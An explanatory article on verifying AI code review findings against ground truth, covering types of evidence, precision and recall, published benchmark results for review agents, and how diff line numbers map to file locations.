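# Checking AI code review findings against ground truth

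## What a finding claims and what can settle it

Code review is the practice of reading a proposed change to a program before it is merged into the main body of code. The reviewers, usually colleagues of the person who wrote the change, look for bugs, design that will be hard to maintain and breaches of the project's conventions. They also learn parts of the program they did not write. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which someone decides which changes deserve attention, gathers the background, reads the code and leaves comments. The author then revises the change, and the cycle repeats until the change is fit to merge.

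Many teams review code one pull request at a time. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge a set of changes from one branch, a separate line of work on the same code, into another. The reviewer mostly looks at the diff, the line-by-line record of what the pull request adds and removes, and can comment on a particular line. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewing one file at a time.

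Language models now write many of these comments. A review agent is a language model that reads a pull request, often searches the repository (the project's files and their history) and runs tools, and then writes review comments, each of which is called a finding. Findings are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, and many are only partly right. For example, the bug may exist but on a different line, or it may matter far more than the comment suggests. A reviewer who has to act on findings needs evidence, independent of the agent, that settles whether they are right. This evidence is usually called ground truth.

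### From diff to comment

GitHub says Copilot code review reads diffs and their metadata and produces comments and suggested changes. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its commercial service of the same name, describes the steps between reading a diff and posting comments. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and draft candidate findings. A verification step checks the candidates against the code's behaviour to filter out false alarms. The service then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one as a comment on a line of code. A run takes 20 minutes on average.

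Agents mostly read during that time. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave agents pull requests that contained known bugs and logged every step. The agents spent 75% of their turns reading files and searching, and 8% running code.

So most findings are inferences. The agent has read code that looks as if it would fail, but has rarely observed the failure. Anthropic's service attaches to each finding an account of how the agent verified it. This helps a human follow the reasoning, but it can't count as ground truth because it comes from the same system as the finding. If the agent ran a command, though, a human can check the result by running it again. In one of the runs that Yang and colleagues examined, for example, Claude Opus 5 installed a development kit and built a small probe to prove that a library file was missing from a program's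 published output.

### The parts of a finding

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) formally defines a finding as a file path, a range of lines, a type (such as security, bug or performance), a severity from low to critical, a description and, optionally, replacement code. This gives a checker up to four claims to test: that the described defect exists, that it is in the stated location, that it is as severe as stated, and that any replacement code would fix it.

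Findings often also imply, without stating it, that the pull request introduced the defect. Anthropic's severity labels account for this by including Pre-existing alongside Important and Nit (for minor issues). The Pre-existing label therefore gives a bug's origin where a reader expects its severity.

An invented example shows how the claims come apart. A developer at an online shop adds a paged order list, so that a customer's orders arrive fifty at a time. The core of the diff is one new function:

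```
 1  def list_orders(request, db):
 2      customer = request.text("customer_id")
 3      page = request.int("page", default=1)
 4      size = request.int("size", default=50)
 5      if page < 1 or not 1 <= size <= 200:
 6          raise BadRequest("page or size out of range")
 7      conn = db.connect()
 8      rows = conn.execute(
 9          "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? "
10          "ORDER BY id LIMIT ? OFFSET ?",
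11          (customer, size, page * size)).fetchall()
12      conn.close()
13      tmp = cached_total(customer)
14      return {"orders": rows, "pages": ceil(tmp / size)}
```

The review agent posts six findings.

| Finding | Claim | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Page 1 skips the first 50 orders. Severity: low | Real, but the severity is high |
| F2 | Division by zero when the page size is 0. Severity: critical | Refuted: line 5 rejects 0 |
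| F3 | The database connection stays open after an error, at line 14 | Real, but the fault lies in lines 8 to 12 |
| F4 | SQL injection through the customer ID. Severity: critical | Refuted: the code binds the parameter |
| F5 | `tmp` is a poor name for a variable | A matter of taste |
| F6 | Cached totals never expire | Real, but older than the pull request |

It also misses that line 2 takes the customer ID from the request and nothing compares it with the person who is logged in. Anyone who can call the function can read anyone's orders.

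F1 is right about the defect and its location, but its severity rating is badly wrong. The last value on line 11 is the number of orders to skip, which should be zero for page 1 but comes to 1 × 50. A customer with fewer than fifty orders therefore opens the page and sees an empty list, and in most shops that is nearly every customer.

F3 describes a real bug but gives the wrong location, line 14. If the database query throws an error, the function stops before line 12 and never closes the connection. After enough such errors, the database may refuse new connections. Line 14 runs only when the query has succeeded, so a reviewer who looks there will find the connection closed and may well dismiss the bug.

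F2 and F4 each cite the line where the reported defect would be, but neither defect exists. F4 reports SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field and the program pastes them into its own query. The question mark on line 9 is a placeholder, so the program sends the query and the customer ID separately, and the database treats the ID as data whatever it contains. If the defects were real, "critical" would be a fair rating for F4 but too high for F2, because a page size of 0 would spoil only one request, for the person who sent it.

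The suggested fix can also be wrong even when the finding is right. If F3 came with an edit that catches the error, closes the connection and returns an empty list, the edit would fix the leak, but a database failure would look to the customer like an account with no orders. Kumar and colleagues score suggested code separately for this sort of reason, from 1 for a fix that is wrong or breaks the code to 5 for one that compiles and is correct.

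Real agents also sometimes comment on the right file without identifying the bug. In the runs that Yang and colleagues logged, agents opened the file with the known bug 95.6% of the time, commented on that file 80.2% of the time, and named the bug 56.2% of the time. In roughly a quarter of runs, the agent commented on the right file but did not name the bug. Some of those comments may have described other real defects, since each task has only one known bug. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) criticizes evaluations that match findings by location alone for ignoring what the comment is about.

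### Kinds of ground truth, from strongest to weakest

A check on a claimed defect can confirm it, refute it or leave it undecided. How reliable the verdict is depends on the evidence behind it, which is ranked here from least to most dependent on opinion.

The strongest evidence is a failure that anyone can reproduce. For F1, a test stores sixty orders, requests page 1 and receives orders 51 to 60, which confirms the defect. For F2, a test sends a page size of 0, and the code rejects it without the predicted crash, which refutes the finding. If the reviewer can run the same test on the code from before the pull request, the result also shows whether the change introduced the problem. Running the F6 test this way shows that its problem existed before the pull request.

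A test doesn't show how severe a bug is, and it depends on someone's expectation of correct behavior, in this case that page 1 should begin with the first order. Failure to reproduce a bug is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist. F3 appears only when the query fails, so a test in which the query always succeeds will never catch it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* grades reviews using executable tests made from human review comments, but a separate coding agent first revises the code based on the review, and the tests run on the result. A failed test may therefore be due to the coding agent's mistake rather than a flaw in the review.

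The next kind of evidence is a later bug fix that the project's own developers confirmed. It is better evidence of harm than a test, because somebody ran into the defect and cared enough to repair it. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole benchmark by taking bugs that open-source projects fixed and tracing each one back to the pull request that introduced it. The tracing is the weak step. It relies on a tool that reports which change last touched each line, so a change that only tidied a line can be blamed for a bug that was already there. Yang and colleagues, who used the same method, had a language model screen 1,168 of their top-ranked pairs, each matching a fix with the change blamed for the bug, and the model kept 736.

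A bug fix also comes months too late for the reviewer who has the pull request open, and it is evidence about only one defect, so it doesn't settle the other findings on the same change. The lack of a fix doesn't refute a finding either. In F6, the totals had been going stale for as long as the cache had existed, and nobody had fixed the problem.

A written specification settles what the code should do. If the shop's documentation numbers pages from 1, then F1 describes a defect rather than a quirk. The database library's manual explains what a placeholder does, which helps refute F4. Even F5 could become more than a matter of taste if the project had a written rule against names like `tmp`.

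A specification describes what code should do, but it can't establish what the code does, and both human and AI reviewers can confuse the two. Yang and colleagues describe a task from Selenium, a browser-testing project, in which a code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code failed to implement it. Every model they tried endorsed the faulty condition. The description was good evidence of what the author wanted, but it was no evidence that the code worked that way.

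Another kind of evidence is agreement among experts who judge independently. It may be the best available for design, readability and much of severity, but it is less reliable than it sounds. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers label the same 60 review comments, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 would be full agreement. Even if three experts agree about F5, that shows only that the name bothers those three.

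Expert-written lists of defects are also never complete. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that each fresh pass over the same 50 pull requests turned up real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign of levelling off. It also reports 41 concerns that at least three tools had raised but that were missing from the list. Some of those may be mistakes that the tools share, but it would be surprising if all of them were. An expert list can therefore confirm a finding that matches an entry, but the lack of a match doesn't show that a finding is wrong.

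The weakest evidence for a finding is that the pull request's author accepted it, either by changing the code in response or by marking the comment as resolved. Acceptance has some value because authors know their project better than any outside expert. But they also have deadlines, and they can accept a wrong finding because the edit is harmless and arguing takes longer. Rejection is no more reliable. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, read 470 discussions under agent comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 67, the developer had found the suggestion incorrect. In 114, the developer had accepted it without marking the thread, and in 25 had agreed but put the work off. In another 12, as in F2, the code already dealt with the problem; one developer replied that the check was "4 lines above".

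A lack of response is even harder to interpret, because an ignored comment may be wrong, unwelcome or unread. More than half of the pull requests in Zhang and colleagues' data show no human activity after the automated review. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports the company's claim that its engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure needs the same caution, because it doesn't count wrong findings that engineers skip without marking.

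Acceptance rates over many comments are useful evidence when comparing tools, but they do not settle whether an individual finding is correct, such as whether F4 is an SQL injection. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to judge 150 comments without seeing how the code authors had responded. The tools that experts rated highly tended to be those whose suggestions code authors acted on (a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools).

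### Precision, recall and what they leave to choice

Once each finding has a verdict, a team can score the tool. Precision is the share of its findings that are right. Recall is the share of the defects present that it finds. With TP for right findings (true positives), FP for wrong ones (false positives) and FN for defects the tool missed (false negatives):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

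The formulas are simple, and almost all the difficulty is in deciding what to count. In the order list example, five of the six findings report a defect, and three of those defects (F1, F3 and F6) are real, so precision is 3/5, or 60%.

A team that wants to know how well the tool reviews changes might leave F6 out, since the change did not cause that bug. Precision then falls to 2/4. If the team instead scores against a fixed list of defects in the change, F6 counts as a false alarm because it isn't on the list, even though the bug is real, and precision falls to 2/5.

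F5, the complaint about `tmp`, could raise precision instead. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) sorts the issues reviewers raise into functional defects, which concern a program's behaviour and correctness, and evolvability defects, which concern how easy the code is to maintain. A team that accepts evolvability defects may well count F5 as valid, which would make precision 4/6, or 67%.

The results also depend on how much of a finding has to be right. In all these figures, F1's wrong severity and F3's wrong line don't count against them. If every part had to be correct, at most one of the five defect claims would pass. Most scoring is more lenient. For instance, Kumar and colleagues' automatic matching allows a line reference to be off by up to five lines, so F3 would pass its location test even though line 14 wouldn't help someone find the bug.

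One minus precision is the false discovery rate, the share of findings that are wrong. Over the five defect claims it is 2/5. Vendors often call this number the false positive rate, but in statistics that term means false alarms divided by all the cases in which there was nothing to find. Code review has no agreed way to count those cases, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated. If every sound line of code counts as one case and the diff has 400 sound lines, two false alarms give a false positive rate of 0.5%, even though 40% of the defect claims were wrong.

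Calculating recall requires a full list of the defects present, which nobody has outside an invented example. Here the change introduced three defects: F1, F3 and the missing ownership check. The agent found two of them, so recall is 2/3. Counting F6 as well raises recall to 3/4, but that figure covers only known defects, and the older code may contain others.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) calls the trade-off between precision and recall the central tension in automated review. A tool that comments freely catches more defects but is wrong more often, while a cautious tool is usually right but misses many. If the agent had posted only finding F1, its precision would have been perfect and its recall 1/3. Commercial tools can come close to this combination of high precision and low recall. Pereira and colleagues judged 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it caught only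 8.1% of the known defects.

The F1 score (no relation to the finding F1) combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool that misses nearly every defect scores low even if its comments are correct. Both values have to cover the same set of defects. For defects the change introduced, precision of 1/2 and recall of 2/3 give an F1 score of 0.57. With F6 included in both, precision of 3/5 and recall of 3/4 give 0.67. Combining the 3/5 precision with the 2/3 recall would be a mistake because they cover different sets of defects.

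These scores all count the missed defect that exposes every customer's orders the same as any other miss. Kumar and colleagues offer a weighted variant in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one and a high one twice as much. If the ownership check is rated critical, F1 high and F3 medium, the agent has found 3 of 7 weighted points, and its recall falls from 67% to 43%.

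## How often automated reviewers are right in published tests

Published scores for review agents vary widely. In three tests from 2026, the best recall was 72%, about 33% and 31%. Reported precision ranges from about one third to nearly two thirds. The tests used different models, which accounts for some of the spread. They also used different kinds of ground truth, which determine which findings can count as right.

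### What each test counts as right

The most common kind of test, according to Yang and colleagues, compares an agent's findings with human reviewers' comments on the same pull request. If the agent reports a real bug that the humans missed, it counts as a false alarm. Suppose the colleague who reviewed the order list commented only on the name `tmp` and the missing ownership check. The agent's finding about the name would count as right, but its findings about the skipped orders and the open connection would count as wrong. The agent would score a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1/2, neither of which describes its review fairly.

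Other tests use bugs that developers fixed later. If customers complained about the empty first page and the shop fixed it, F1 counts as a hit. The other five findings don't affect the agent's score, because the test has only one known bug for each pull request. Such a test measures only recall, and only for bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so the missing ownership check could be left out for years.

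Researchers can also inject bugs into correct code, so they know exactly what each bug is and where it is. But injected bugs tend to be small and familiar, such as a deleted null check, and they often appear in a diff of only a few lines. This makes them easier to find than most real bugs.

The last kind of ground truth is what developers do with a finding. It needs no answer key and works on private code, but it is the weakest evidence, for the reasons given earlier. Cihan and colleagues' *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2025), which Yang and colleagues cite, covered 4,335 industry pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but also reported that some were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant.

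### How CRBugBench works

The fullest evidence on recall comes from CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues built at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 1,800 tasks is a pull request with one known bug. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 popular open-source repositories and 800 come from two proprietary repositories at one large company.

In half of the public tasks, human reviewers caught the bug before the merge. To find these bugs, the researchers collected 1.4 million review threads and removed comments that were very short, that came from bots or the code's own author, or that the author had rejected. They sampled about 90 threads per repository, 8,639 in all, and used a language model to discard threads that weren't about bugs, such as remarks on style or requests for tests, which left 865 bugs.

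In the other half, the bug escaped review. The researchers started from merged pull requests whose titles or labels suggested a fix, and kept those linked to a properly described issue. They traced each fix back by the method described earlier. When this led to several pull requests, they identified the one with the largest share of the changed lines as the source of the bug. A language model then screened out doubtful pairs and vague bug reports, leaving 689 pairs. The final public set has 500 tasks of each kind.

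The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 97%. If it is close to the 37 in 40 found here, even a perfect reviewer would score only a little over 90%.

The agent receives the repository as it stood at the time, with later history removed, along with the pull request's title, description and diff. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings, ranked by severity. The researchers restricted internet access, but one run still fetched about 25 archived web pages. Their AI-assisted audit of the logs found no cheating.

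Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then compare each finding with the known bug, and a majority vote determines whether they match. On 40 reviews that the researchers labelled themselves, their labels agreed with the panel's at a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is very high, but the panel's task is fairly easy because it only checks whether a comment describes a particular bug, not whether other comments are true.

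### Recall in CRBugBench

The main score is recall in the top five, the share of tasks in which one of the agent's five highest-ranked findings matches the known bug. Claude Opus 5 came first with 71.9%. It found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, scored 47.7%. An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on average and took just under ten minutes.

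The score depends heavily on how many findings a person is willing to read. These are averages over the two halves of the public set:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bug is the first finding | 36% | 42% |
| In the top three | 47% | 63% |
| In the top five | 48% | 72% |
| In the top ten | 48% | 77% |
| Findings per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |

Opus 5 lists the known bug first only about 6 percentage points more often than Opus 4.6 does. The gap is wider when later findings are counted, because Opus 4.6 usually stops after two or three findings and Opus 5 writes about six.

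Asking for more findings can raise the same model's recall. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a prompt that encouraged a comprehensive review, its findings per review rose from about 2.8 to 4.7, and its recall in the top five rose from 58% to 64%. Part of Opus 5's lead may therefore come from a lower threshold for commenting. The same prompt barely helped Opus 5, presumably because it was already writing long lists.

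Agents rank their findings well, with 89% of the known bugs they named anywhere in a review appearing among the first three findings. Upgrading to a newer model is less dependable than the averages suggest, because the newer model can miss bugs that its predecessor caught. Such losses reached 8.9% in some pairings of models, but were at most 1.2% when the newer model was Opus 5.

CRBugBench does not measure precision. Opus 5 names the known bug in about 77% of reviews and writes 6.3 findings per review. If one finding matches in each review that names the bug, about 12% of its findings describe the known bug. The other 88% may be real bugs, trivia or false alarms, and nobody checked which. On the same assumption, the share for Opus 4.6 is about 21%. Precision may not have fallen, since the additional findings could all be right, but a team can't tell from these results how much time it would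 waste on Opus 5's longer lists.

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that humans and the best agent together catch 82.1%. The 50% also needs care, because it follows from how they built the set. Reviewers had caught the bug in half of the tasks and missed it in the other half. The combined figure is all of the first half plus 64.2% of the second. The researchers note that their mining found the two kinds of bug in nearly equal numbers, but those numbers depend on their filters, and bugs that nobody has discovered belong to neither half. The 64.2% is more informative, since it is the share of the bugs missed by human reviewers in this set that the best agent found.

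Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the proprietary repositories, which average more than 100,000 source files each, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. The bug was visible in the diff alone in 22.8% of the proprietary tasks and 46.1% of the public ones, and adjusting for this explained 20% of the gap. Much of the rest may be because the models lack knowledge of the company's domain. Some may be because the models remembered public bugs and fixes, which could have been in their training data, while the company's code certainly was not. For a team that works on private code, 71.9% is probably too optimistic.

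Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they ran the models in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. They report that the tool did better than Anthropic's Claude Code, but another group should repeat this result before anyone relies on it.

### Which bugs agents miss

In the logged runs described earlier, agents opened the right file almost every time but named the bug in little more than half of the runs, so failing to open the file explains few of their misses. Opus 5, the best agent, commented on the right file in 91.9% of runs and named the bug in 75%. It therefore missed the known bug in almost one in five of the runs where it commented on the faulty file.

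The agent sometimes assumes that a defective line is correct and checks the rest of the file against it, as Opus 5 did in a task from Elasticsearch, a search engine. A comment on one part of a file is therefore not evidence that the agent found no problems in the rest.

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to find out which features make a bug harder to catch. It estimates how each feature relates to the odds of detection while holding the others constant. The odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so a 50% chance has odds of 1. An odds ratio below 1 means the feature is associated with a lower chance of detection. The last column shows how each ratio would change an agent's chance of finding a bug if that chance were otherwise 50%.

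| Feature | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.906 | 66% |
| The change mixes more kinds of file | 0.795 | 44% |
| The diff is larger, by one standard deviation on a log scale | 0.591 | 37% |
| The pull request is itself a bug fix | 0.521 | 34% |
| The bug affects usability rather than function | 0.454 | 31% |

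Neither programming language nor repository size had a clear effect. The researchers suggest that bug fixes are harder because the agent focuses more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. This explanation is a guess, and the ratios show association, not causation. A language model assigned the severity and visibility labels, so labeling errors could distort the results.

The same data suggest that people are relatively better at catching maintainability problems, and agents at catching severe bugs. But a bug counts as "caught by people" here only because it came from the half of the set that reviewers had flagged.

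### Tests with lower recall

CR-Bench-v2, by Pereira and colleagues, also traces bugs back from later fixes, but the best systems tested found only about a third of them. It uses 174 tasks from 11 Python projects, 63 of them from the web framework Django. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. None could open other files or run code. In one setup, each model read the diff once. In the other, it then went back over its own review to look for bugs it had missed, which raised the share of bugs found from 28.9% to 33.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 23.4% to 33.7% for GPT-5-mini.

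Using weaker models without tools would explain a lower score. Faulty tasks might also contribute, since no agent can find a bug in a pull request that doesn't contain it. Pereira and colleagues keep a task if the blamed lines lead back to a single pull request, and they describe no check that this pull request introduced the bug. Yang and colleagues ran such a check on their own candidates and rejected 37% of them.

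GPT-5-mini's similar scores on both tests suggest that the tests differ less than their headline figures imply. The model found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and, counting only its top five findings, 33.4% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench. The match may be partly coincidence, because the model could search the repository in only one of the tests. Still, it suggests that CRBugBench's headline figure is much higher mainly because it reflects better models and includes bugs that humans had already caught.

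*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026; not the Kumar of Kumar and colleagues) uses human comments as the standard. Kumar scored eight models on 100 of the set's 350 pull requests, which come from 65 repositories. When the models worked from the diff and a short summary, recall ranged from 21% for GPT-4o-mini to 31% for DeepSeek V3. The abstract gives the bottom of the range as 15%, but no model in the results table scored that low.

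Several things lower these numbers. The standard includes whatever substantive points reviewers raised, and some of those are matters of preference that an agent looking for bugs has no reason to mention. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are old. Each prompt was also limited to about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and if a file did not fit, the software left out the whole file. The median pull request in the full set adds 158 lines, so in larger ones the model may never have seen the code that the human commented on.

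Kumar also found that all eight models scored lower when he added surrounding code to the prompt, and he advises teams to supply only the diff. This advice doesn't easily apply to current agents, because his models received a fixed block of text, whereas the agents in CRBugBench searched the repository and chose what to read. He estimates that a second human reviewer would find 50–70% of the issues, but he did not test any human reviewers.

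### Injected bugs against real pull requests

Kumar and colleagues compared five models on 100 small diffs with injected bugs and 50 real pull requests. They tested the March 2026 versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini, Minimax M2.7 and GLM-5 Turbo. Haiku did best on both sets, with an F1 score of 0.85 on the injected bugs and 0.07 on the real pull requests. Kumar and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests overstate ability by an order of magnitude.

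The 50 real pull requests are bug fixes, and the answer key treats the lines that each fix removed or changed as the location of the bug. A model that rightly finds nothing wrong with a correct fix therefore scores zero. The low score may reflect this answer key more than how well models review real code, so it doesn't support a strong claim about their performance.

The doubtful answer key also weakens the paper's claim about size. The paper reports that Haiku's F1 score falls from 0.66 on diffs under 10 lines to 0.04 on diffs over 150. But no injected diff is longer than 40 lines, so all the larger diffs are bug fixes, which are scored against that key. The regression in CRBugBench is better evidence that large changes are harder to review, because it compares tasks of the same kind.

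Another result can't be right as described. Kumar and colleagues report that pooling two models' findings lowered recall, but the pooled findings would still include every bug the first model found.

The study was also part of a project at VibeOps, a company with its own automated review product, and it used that product's prompt. Vendors that run benchmarks choose the tasks, the prompts and what to publish, so their results are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often automated reviewers are right.

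### How many findings are wrong

The tests that attempt to measure precision disagree as well, and each has a bias that a reader can partly correct for.

*From Static to Dynamic* presents MCR-Bench, a test with 2,269 tasks from pull requests that went through at least two rounds of review. The ground truth is the set of defects that human reviewers raised. A language model extracted them, and at least two experienced developers then checked each task. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had precision between 46% and 63% and recall between 34% and 63%.

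The models could read the earlier discussion between author and reviewers. The answer key includes defects from earlier rounds, so a model could pick up some of them from that discussion, which probably raises both scores. But a real defect that no reviewer mentioned counts as a false alarm, which lowers precision. About 65% of the defects concern maintainability, such as wording, layout and structure, and fewer than 1% concern security, so precision on this set doesn't show how often a security finding is right.

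Four programmers also sorted the false alarms by cause. In 32.5%, the model reported a defect that the author had already fixed. In 27.8%, it presented an optional suggestion or a speculative concern as a defect. In another 22.4%, it lacked information about the project's conventions, and in 12.1%, it failed to account for which versions of a language or library the project had to support. An agent reviewing a pull request for the first time is very unlikely to make the first kind of error, but it could make the others.

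Kumar uses three labels to account for gaps in human comments. A finding is confirmed if it matches a human comment, plausible if it is factually correct but no human raised it, and fabricated if it is false or refers to code outside the prompt. Fabricated findings made up 19% of GPT-4o's output, 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 42% of Llama 3.3 70B's.

These shares of fabricated findings may be too high because the prompt asked for four to six issues per pull request, which makes a model more likely to invent some when there are fewer. A true remark about code left out of the prompt would also count as fabricated. GPT-5.2 assigned the labels. When Kumar applied the same rules to 30 findings without seeing those labels, his matched on 83% of them.

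Kumar and colleagues also ran two models on a benchmark from Martian AI, which has 50 real pull requests and 136 comments that people selected as the right answers. Precision was 33% for Haiku 4.5 and 35% for Sonnet 4.6. The human list is bound to be incomplete, so some findings that don't match it must be real defects, and 35% is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The share of Sonnet's findings that Kumar did not label fabricated, 77%, is closer to a maximum, because many plausible findings are too trivial to call defects. The two figures come from different pull requests and prompts, but they suggest that roughly between one third and three quarters of Sonnet's findings are right.

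The "usefulness rate" in CR-Bench-v2 can't be used as a measure of precision. When three models judged the same comments by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6%. The judges' instructions help explain these results. The judges saw the comment, a description of the known bug and the names of the files in the fix, but not the code under review, and were told to reject a comment only if it was really unhelpful. A convincing false claim about the unseen code would easily pass. Pereira and colleagues themselves advise comparing agents only under the same judge.

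None of these tests included a human check of every finding the agents wrote, and none measured precision for the models that lead CRBugBench. The best evidence on recall and the best evidence on precision therefore come from different generations of models.

### One model in four studies

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, took part in four of the studies. Its results show how far a score can move while the model stays the same:

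| Study and ground truth | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: bugs that escaped review | 23% in the top five | Not measured |
| Kumar: human comments, with little context | 31% | 35% of findings fabricated |
| Kumar and colleagues: Martian's selected comments | 41% | 33% |
| Yang and colleagues: bugs that reviewers caught | 43% in the top five | Not measured |
| *From Static to Dynamic*: reviewers' defects, with earlier discussion | 63% | 58% |

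Recall nearly triples from the first row to the last. The two CRBugBench rows are the cleanest comparison because they used the same agent, prompt and judges. Haiku's recall was almost twice as high for bugs that human reviewers had caught as for bugs they had missed. Opus 5 shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. The bugs that people overlook seem to be harder for agents too, so a test built on reviewers' comments will tend to overstate how well an agent finds the bugs that people miss.

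The software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. In MCR-Bench, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.54 when the researchers prompted it directly and 0.31 when it ran inside PR-Agent, a review tool designed for a single pass. Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before it answers, made a similar difference in CRBugBench. Raising it from low to maximum increased the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

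These choices have no standard answer. Khan and colleagues, who surveyed 99 papers on code review, describe the available datasets as scattered and widely different in design. They cite an earlier review by Wang and colleagues that counted 457 metrics in 112 studies. A review agent's score is therefore hard to use without the model version, the ground truth, the number of findings counted and the tools the agent could use.

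## Checking the file and line reference

A reviewer should check a finding's location first, because every later check depends on reading the right code. The procedure has five steps.

1. Find out which commit the agent reviewed. A commit is a saved version of the code, and a pull request often gains new ones while a review is under way.
2. Open the named file as it stood at that commit. For example, `git show 9c48853:orders.py` prints `orders.py` at the commit whose identifier begins with 9c48853.
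3. Compare any code quoted in the finding with the text at the cited line.
4. If they differ, search for the function or variable that the finding names, first in that file and then in the rest of the repository. `git grep -n "conn.execute" 9c48853` lists every match with its line number.
5. Decide whether the finding is misplaced or describes code that does not exist. If some code fits the description, the finding is misplaced, and the reviewer should continue as if it had cited the right line. If nothing fits, search the lines that the pull request deleted before concluding that the agent invented the code.

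The second step matters because a diff shows only a few lines around each change. For *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 80 engineers checked review comments on 200 pull requests and recorded how much code each comment depended on. Of the 1,505 comments in the final set, 754 depended only on the diff, 518 on the rest of the file and 233 on other parts of the repository. A reviewer who reads only the diff would therefore lack the necessary context for about half of them.

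### How a diff numbers its lines

A diff consists of hunks. Each hunk contains some changed lines and usually a few unchanged ones on either side, called context. Suppose the shop had already merged a stub of `list_orders` that always returned an empty list, and the pull request only adds the query. The hunk would look like this, with line numbers added on the left:

```
@@ -200,6 +212,8 @@
old  new
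200  212            raise BadRequest("page or size out of range")
201  213        conn = db.connect()
202  214        rows = []
     215   +    rows = conn.execute(PAGE_SQL,
     216   +        (customer, size, page * size)).fetchall()
203  217        conn.close()
204  218        tmp = cached_total(customer)
205  219        return {"orders": rows, "pages": ceil(tmp / size)}
```

In the header, `-200,6` means the hunk covers six lines of the old file, starting at line 200. `+212,8` means it covers eight lines of the new file, starting at line 212. Context lines have a number in both files, added lines only in the new file, and deleted lines only in the old one. The new numbers start 12 higher because earlier hunks added 12 more lines than they removed. After the two added lines, the difference is 14, so old line 203 is new line 217.

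Finding F3, the connection left open after an error, concerns the query that starts on line 215. That is the fourth line of the hunk, so its number is 212 + 3, and it has no number in the old file. Here is what a reviewer would see after each of several mistakes:

| Line cited | The agent's mistake | What is at that line in the new file |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | Counted from 200, where the hunk starts in the old file | Code above `list_orders`, probably another function |
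| 4 | Counted lines within the hunk | The top of the file, probably an import |
| 23 | Counted lines from the first hunk header in the file | Also near the top of the file |
| 216 | Added 4 to 212 instead of 3 | The second half of the same statement |
| 219 | Cited the end of the function instead of the query | The return statement |

The count is 23 if a single 18-line hunk comes before this hunk's header. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request review comments* calls this count the `position`. GitHub is replacing it with a line number and a side, where LEFT means a deleted line and RIGHT means an added or unchanged one.

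A reference to line 4 is obviously wrong, but one to line 203 can mislead a reviewer who looks it up in the old file, because that line contains `conn.close()`, which seems relevant to a finding about an open connection. Converting old line numbers to new ones by hand is also error-prone. Adding the header's difference of 12 to old line 203 gives 215, but `conn.close()` is on line 217 in the new file.

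The same line number can also refer to two different lines in one hunk. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a hunk from a terminal program called waveterm, with the header `@@ -322,6 +321,4 @@`. The fault is on new line 324, which reads a value that may be missing. Old line 324 is a closing brace that the pull request deleted. If a finding gives the line number without the side (old or new), a reviewer can't tell which line it refers to.

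Comments that span several lines cause a smaller problem. GitHub stores the first line of the range as `start_line` and the last as `line`, so a reviewer or script that reads only `line` gets the end of the range, which may not be where the fault is.

### When the code or the comment moves

A review can take so long that the author pushes another commit before the comments appear. Suppose that commit adds five imports at the top of the file, which moves the query from line 215 to line 220. Line 215 now reads the page size from the request. A reviewer who opens the latest version would think the agent had confused the database connection with the page size.

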